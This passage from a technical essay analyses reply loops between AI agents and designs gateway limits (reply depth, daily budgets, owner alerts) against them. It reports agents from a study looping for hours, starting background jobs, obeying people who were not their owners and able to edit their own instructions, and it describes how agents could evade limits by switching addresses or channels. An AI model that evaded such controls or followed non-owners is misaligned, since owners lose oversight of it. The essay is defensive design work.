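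The second premise fails whenever agents have work to do together, as Doug and Mira did. OpenClaw's developers evidently expect this. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, agents on Discord, Slack and Mattermost accept messages from other bots by default, subject to the usual access rules. In *Help Request*, a forum post from January 2026, an owner wanted his agent to reply when another bot mentioned it, but the agent answered him and ignored the bot.

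Silence also causes more problems with AI agents than with vacation responders. If two agents are arranging a delivery and one stops replying before the final confirmation, the delivery may appear in only one calendar. Silence can even lead to more messages, as it did with the two agents that wrote to their sleeping owner more than 60 times.

Most agents keep one address for a long time. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed a lot of human help to open their first email accounts. But an agent can start another agent with its own account, and some help desks already use a new address for every ticket.

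The last premise holds up best because a loop still ends if either side's gain is zero. But getting an agent's gain to zero is difficult. Ash repeatedly announced that it had finished, then kept replying. *Agents of Chaos* puts its agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, meaning they could carry out well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. A rule that stops loops therefore belongs in the gateway, the software between an agent and its mail or chat account, which can block a message regardless of the model's output.

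### Headers that name an agent's owner

Two Google engineers have proposed a new way to mark agents' mail. Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), in *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, define two header fields, either of which declares that an AI agent sent the message. Agent-of contains the email addresses of the people responsible for the agent. Agent-attribution contains similar information in a form that only programs can read, with room for more complicated arrangements, such as one agent acting for another. A reply from Ben's agent might then have this header:

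```
From: Ben's assistant <assistant@example.org>
To: ana@example.com
Subject: Lunch on Thursday
Agent-of: ben@example.org
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
```

The draft is dated 19 June 2026 and was still at its first version in late August. It is an individual proposal for an experimental document, and it expires on 21 December unless renewed.

Anyone can put a false name in a header, so the draft relies on two existing authentication methods. With DKIM, a domain adds a cryptographic signature that covers the parts of the message it chooses. A program that uses the new fields must check that the signature is valid and covers them. It must then apply a test from the DMARC standard, which compares the domain in an address with the domain that signed the message. In the example, both domains are example.org, so Ana's software can accept that Ben is responsible. If a stranger at another domain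 put Ben's address in Agent-of, the test would fail.

The test will also fail for some honest owners. Suppose Carla has a personal address at a large mail provider and rents an agent that writes from the rental company's domain. The company can sign the message, but its signature doesn't match her address. Her agent's mail would need a signature from her provider too, which may be hard to get. So the scheme suits companies with their own domains better than individuals.

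Chuang and Gustafsson want people who get unwanted mail from an agent to be able to ask its owner to stop it. This would help with loops, since the owner of a looping agent may not know it is looping. But the draft has no rule on whether a program may answer a message that has these fields, so two agents could both use Agent-of correctly and still answer each other endlessly.

The field also adds a fifth address to which a program could reply. If Ana's agent automatically sent complaints to Ben's address and Ben had a responder on, the complaints could start another loop. Chuang and Gustafsson could prevent this by reserving the address for people, much as Moore advises responders not to answer Reply-To.

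### Whether agents need new headers

Ten months before the Google draft, members of the IETF's structured email mailing list discussed whether agents need new headers. Adam Sobieski suggested From-Agent and To-Agent fields. He then suggested an Attention field, like the "ATTN:" line on an envelope, for mail meant for somebody's agent. Michael Richardson liked that idea.

John Levine thought ordinary mail was enough for the case Sobieski had described, in which an agent tries to arrange a meeting with another person's agent. The first agent would send a message, and the second would read it, reply and file it in a folder for mail it had dealt with. He argued that anyone whose agent can't sort its own mail should look for a better one. Two days later he added that people had been sending mail to scripts "forever", and pointed to filters such as procmail and Sieve. Sobieski was pleased to learn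 that the old Sender field might work, with Ben's name in From and his agent's in Sender.

Levine was writing about how to get a message to the correct program, and he seems right about that, since agents already exchange mail without special headers. But his example includes no rule for ending the exchange. If the second agent replies, the first may reply again, and neither the Sender field nor a folder of finished mail would stop them.

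His experience with scripts supports a different argument for the existing conventions. Auto-Submitted is already a standard, and many responders check for it. If Ben's agent marks its mail with that field, Ana's old vacation program will not reply, even though the program doesn't recognize Agent-of. The two fields convey different facts, so an agent could send both.

### Why ignoring all automatic mail goes too far

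Nylas recommends that agents skip any message with an automatic marker, including Microsoft's X-Auto-Response-Suppress header. It claims, without giving test results, that this check has almost no false positives. That is doubtful for Microsoft's header, because a person may add it to an email to thousands of customers. The rule still makes sense for an agent that sends sales emails, because a vacation notice doesn't show whether the recipient wants to buy.

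The rule works badly when both programs are agents. Suppose Ana asks her agent to arrange lunch with Ben, and her agent and Ben's need four messages to do it.

1. Ana's agent offers Tuesday or Thursday.
2. Ben's agent chooses Thursday.
3. Ana's agent suggests a café at 12:30.
4. Ben's agent accepts.

If Ana's agent marks its first message as automatic and Ben's agent ignores all mail marked that way, the exchange ends at step 1. Ana's agent gets no reply and can't tell whether Ben is busy or his agent has discarded the offer.

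A developer could restore the conversation by leaving out the marker. Ana's agent would then get an answer from Ben's, but it would also get answers from vacation programs and help desks that treated its mail as a person's. The strict rule depends on agents marking their mail as automatic, but it gives developers a reason to hide this.

It is better to keep the marker and change how agents respond to it. A vacation program should still stay silent when it finds the marker, but an agent could reply and start counting the replies in the exchange. RFC 3834 already allows exceptions of this kind, but an agent that relies on one needs some other protection against loops.

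### What agent software counts

Several developers already limit the number of messages agents exchange, although their limits count different things.

| Software | What it counts | Limit | When a new count starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | automatic replies in a row to one sender | the developer's choice | a person may reset it |
| AG2 | automatic replies in a row to one sender | 100 by default | when a program creates the agent anew |
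| OpenClaw, pairs of bots | messages between two bots | 20 in 60 seconds by default | as time passes |
| OpenClaw, groups of agents | rounds and agents' turns | 4 rounds and 32 turns | with each new incoming message |
| OpenClaw, separate sessions | replies back and forth | up to 5 | with each new request |
| Cloudflare | earlier messages listed in the header | 100 | when a reply omits the list |

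AutoGen is Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. In its *Terminating Conversations Between Agents*, two agents play comedians. Joe asks Cathy for a joke, she tells one, he answers, and she tells another. If Joe is limited to one consecutive automatic reply to the same sender, he doesn't answer the second joke. The developer can also set a phrase, such as "good bye", that ends the conversation.

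AG2, which continues AutoGen's code, limits each agent to 100 such replies by default, so two agents could send about 200 messages between them. In the default mode, an agent that reaches the limit asks a person what to do.

This comes close to counting reply depth, but the count exists only while the agent's program is running. A program can load an earlier conversation into a new AG2 agent, but the new agent's count always starts at zero. If a mail program created a new agent for each incoming email, the count would restart each time, as a hop count does with each reply, and would never go past one.

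OpenClaw has three separate limits. According to OpenClaw's *Session Tools*, two agent sessions may alternate messages for up to five turns, and an agent can stop sooner by replying with the reserved word REPLY_SKIP. According to a copy of an earlier version of the page, an owner could lower this limit but not raise it. When a group of agents all receive the same message, a coordinating program allows four rounds and 32 turns, which would give eight agents four turns each. A new message from outside restarts the count.

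The limit on pairs of bots covers loops in chat channels. After more than 20 messages in 60 seconds, the gateway blocks the pair for another 60 seconds. Since it drops the blocked messages, a fast loop should end there, unless a person or a scheduled job restarts it. But a language model can easily take longer than three seconds to write a reply, which keeps the pair below 20 messages a minute. Two agents that sent one message every four seconds between them would stay under the limit and exchange 21,600 messages a day. OpenClaw's documentation says that slower exchanges can continue.

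Cloudflare, which provides an email service for developers, uses a count that carries over from one email to the next. A reply normally has a References field, which lists the Message-IDs of the earlier messages in the thread. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, the service's reply function refuses to answer a message with more than 100 entries in that field. This limit can catch a reply loop because the list grows when somebody replies. When Cloudflare (2025) announced the rule, it attributed the list's growth to mail servers that handle the message, but that is how Received lines grow.

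The function also sends at most one reply to each incoming message, and only to the sender, so its gain can't exceed 1. Without that restriction, a limit of 100 might take effect far too late, as Bernstein showed for hop counts.

The References field has two weaknesses. First, it also lists messages written by people, so two colleagues who have kept one thread going for months could reach the limit without any loop. Second, it works only if the other program copies the list. The responder that kept sending Grubb's help desk "a completely new message" would have restarted the count each time.

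### Counting since a person last wrote

Reply depth avoids the first weakness because it resets to zero when a person writes. It can also catch a slow loop, because it doesn't go down as time passes. The tenth automatic message in a row has a depth of 10 whether the exchange has taken a minute or a week.

The count also includes messages that aren't replies, so it would have covered the ones that two agents sent to their sleeping owner.

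A program can find the depth by reading a number that the other program has written in the message, as Palme proposed for email, or by counting the messages it has seen. The two methods give the same result when two agents take turns, but not in a group.

Suppose five agents in a channel each answer every message from the other four, so the gain is 4. If each reply carries a number one higher than the number in the message it answers, and the agents stop at 10, they send 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 messages. If every gateway instead counts all the automatic messages in the channel since a person last wrote, and stops its agent at 10, the agents send ten messages plus a few that were already on their way when the count reached 10. A gateway should therefore keep its own count and use the number in another program's message only as extra evidence.

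An agent also needs a way to tell whether a sender is a person. Discord labels bot accounts, but an agent might be using an ordinary account. Email has no such label, and a valid DKIM signature shows which domain sent a message, not whether a human typed it. Names are even less reliable. *Agents of Chaos*, in which a researcher changed a Discord display name to match an owner's, warns that a displayed identity is not verified authority.

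The safest rule is to reset the count only when someone on the owner's list writes from an account that no agent can use. All other messages add to the count, since they might be automatic.

### A design with numbers

The following design shows how these rules could work together. It is only an illustration. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are guesses that an owner would need to adjust. Each agent has a gateway that applies four rules:

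1. **Depth limit.** The gateway counts the messages in an exchange since a verified person last wrote. Its agent may send ordinary messages up to number 9.
2. **Closing message.** The agent's next message, number 10 or 11, has to be a closing message, which states what the two sides have agreed and what remains open. Nobody may answer it automatically, much as IRC bots must not answer a NOTICE. The gateway then blocks further messages to that correspondent until a verified person writes.
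3. **Budget.** The agent may send each correspondent no more than 30 messages a day, across all threads. The gateway drops any further messages instead of saving them for the next day.
4. **Alert.** When either limit stops an exchange, the gateway tells the owner once. The alert gives the number of messages, the highest depth, and the last person who wrote.

An agent that finishes early can send its closing message sooner. Ana and Ben's agents need four messages to arrange lunch, so the fourth can be the closing message, and nobody gets an alert.

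Suppose Ash writes to Flux and the two start answering each other. The table shows how many messages they send if neither has a reason to stop.

| Gateways that follow the design | Total messages |
|---|---|
| both | 10 |
| only Flux's | 11 |
| only Ash's | 12 |
| neither | no limit |

In the first row, Flux sends the closing message as number 10, and Ash's gateway stops Ash from answering. In the second, Ash answers the closing message, but Flux's gateway stops Flux from replying again. In the third, Flux sends an ordinary message as number 10, Ash sends a closing message as number 11, and Flux answers it. Ash's gateway then blocks any further reply from Ash. One gateway is therefore enough to end the loop, as it is with sender suppression, even if the other agent has no markers or limits.

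The first two rules need a gateway because a model may ignore its instructions. Nylas also advises developers to enforce such controls outside the model. Its guide to agents that send mail without human review suggests limits of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day from each mailbox, a list of permitted recipients, and a switch that lets anyone stop the agent from sending. These precautions are useful, but the limits cover all recipients together. A loop with one customer could use up the hour's 50 messages and leave every other customer without a reply until the hour was over.

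### The relay and the false alarm

The relay between Ash and Flux lasted about an hour, according to the corrected account. But the first account's version, 60,000 tokens over nine days, or about 6,700 a day, is still a good example of a slow loop.

If each message had 200 tokens, the agents would have sent 300 messages, or one every 43 minutes. Each agent would have sent about 17 a day, which is far below Nylas's suggested maximum and OpenClaw's limit on pairs of bots, and also below the illustrative design's budget of 30 messages a day. An owner watching for a sudden rise in traffic would have seen nothing unusual.

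The depth limit would have stopped the relay at its tenth message, after about six and a half hours and 2,000 tokens. If the relay had run for an hour at one message a minute, the tenth message would have come after nine minutes. Nylas's hourly maximum would not have stopped this faster relay either, because each agent would have sent only 30 messages.

The design would still have missed part of the damage. Flux had set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash. The gateway could block any resulting messages, but the checks would continue to use tokens. The design would have entirely missed Ash's two background scripts in the earlier test with the changing file, because they didn't send messages. The alert should therefore also list the jobs and scripts an agent has started.

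In the false alarm, a person kept prompting the agents. If that person was on the owner's list of verified people and each prompt led to four messages, the depth would never have exceeded 4, and the first rule would not have applied.

The budget might have stopped the exchange, because each agent would have sent two messages per prompt and reached its limit of 30 after 15 prompts. The owner would then have received an alert showing a highest depth of 4 and the name of the person who kept writing. That would have been a reason to talk to that person or raise the budget, but not to shut Flux down.

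### Long negotiations and busy owners

The depth limit will sometimes stop an exchange that both owners want. Two agents negotiating the price, delivery and payment terms of an order could easily need more than ten messages. An owner can raise the limit for a known partner. If each side sends one reply at a time, raising the limit from 10 to 40 allows four times as many messages, which is still a small number. In a group with a high gain, the owner would have to be more careful about raising it.

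The closing message matters most in these cases. If the gateway stops a negotiation after the buyer's agent has accepted a price but before the seller's agent has confirmed the quantity, the owners might understand the deal differently. A closing message that lists what is settled reduces this risk, though a model could get the list wrong.

The owner can also let the exchange continue, which resets the count. If an agent conducts 100 negotiations a day and 5% reach the limit, the owner has a manageable five requests to read. If half reached it, the owner would have 50 and might start approving them without reading them, so the count would reset even though no person had reviewed the exchange.

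Customers are a harder case because the help desk's gateway can't verify that a person wrote a message. Even if Ana writes by hand, her messages add to the count. If she writes first, the agent can send her four ordinary answers, but its fifth has to be a closing message, and a member of staff then takes over. That may suit a customer whose problem the agent hasn't solved in four attempts, but it would annoy one asking a series of quick questions. The help desk could choose a higher limit, but a loop with Ana's vacation responder would then run longer.

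### False counts and new identities

In an exchange between two agents, a count that is missing or too low does little harm, because each gateway handles every message and can keep its own count. A count that is too high is more dangerous, because if the gateway accepted it, a stranger could write "9" in a first message and make the agent close the conversation at once. The gateway should therefore ignore counts from senders it can't authenticate.

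The number is most useful when three agents form a circle. Suppose Ash writes to Flux, Flux writes to Quinn, another agent on the same server, and Quinn writes to Ash. No two agents answer each other, so a gateway that counts by correspondent would record only one-way messages. If each agent passed the number on, it would reveal the circle after ten messages. Without the number, the budget would stop the circle once one agent had sent its neighbour 30 messages in a day. A circle that stayed below 30 a day would continue unless the gateway also counted the unanswered messages in each direction.

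An agent could evade both limits by changing its address. The Agent-of field could help, because Chuang and Gustafsson recommend that an agent that starts another pass on the names of the people responsible. A gateway could then give all of Ben's agents one count and one budget. But someone who owns a domain can invent any number of people there, and a help desk that creates a new address for each ticket may not use the field. So the gateway also needs a total limit for strangers, like the one Nylas suggests. That limit stops the loop but leaves some genuine strangers unanswered.

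Chat systems have the same weakness. OpenClaw can't identify two Telegram bots that post only in the name of a channel, and according to its documentation, its limit on pairs of bots doesn't apply to them.

### Exchanges that change channels

Two agents may start a conversation on Discord and continue it by email. If each service has its own message count, the count starts over when they switch. OpenClaw counts Discord messages separately for each channel, so two bots could also restart the count by moving to another channel on the same server. On Telegram, it uses one count for all the topics in a forum chat.

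A gateway could keep one count of messages for each correspondent across mail and chat, but only if it had a record of which accounts belonged to the same correspondent. All of the agent's messages would also have to go through it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had full use of a command line and sent mail through a separate program, so a limit on their Discord accounts would not have affected their email. They could also edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The gateway should therefore hold the account passwords itself and keep its limits where the agent can't edit them.

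### Standing instructions

A person told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. One could argue that this person had approved every message in the relay, and that a gateway should not stop agents that are following instructions.

Reply depth measures how long it has been since a person last looked at the exchange. An instruction given on Monday doesn't show that anybody is still looking on Friday, so it should reset the count only once, when the person gives it. An owner who wants a longer exchange can set a higher limit with an end date, such as 100 messages by Friday evening.

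Only the owner should be able to lift the limit. The person who started the relay didn't own either agent, and the agents in the study complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners. If any of those people could have lifted the limit by asking, it would not have stopped the relay.
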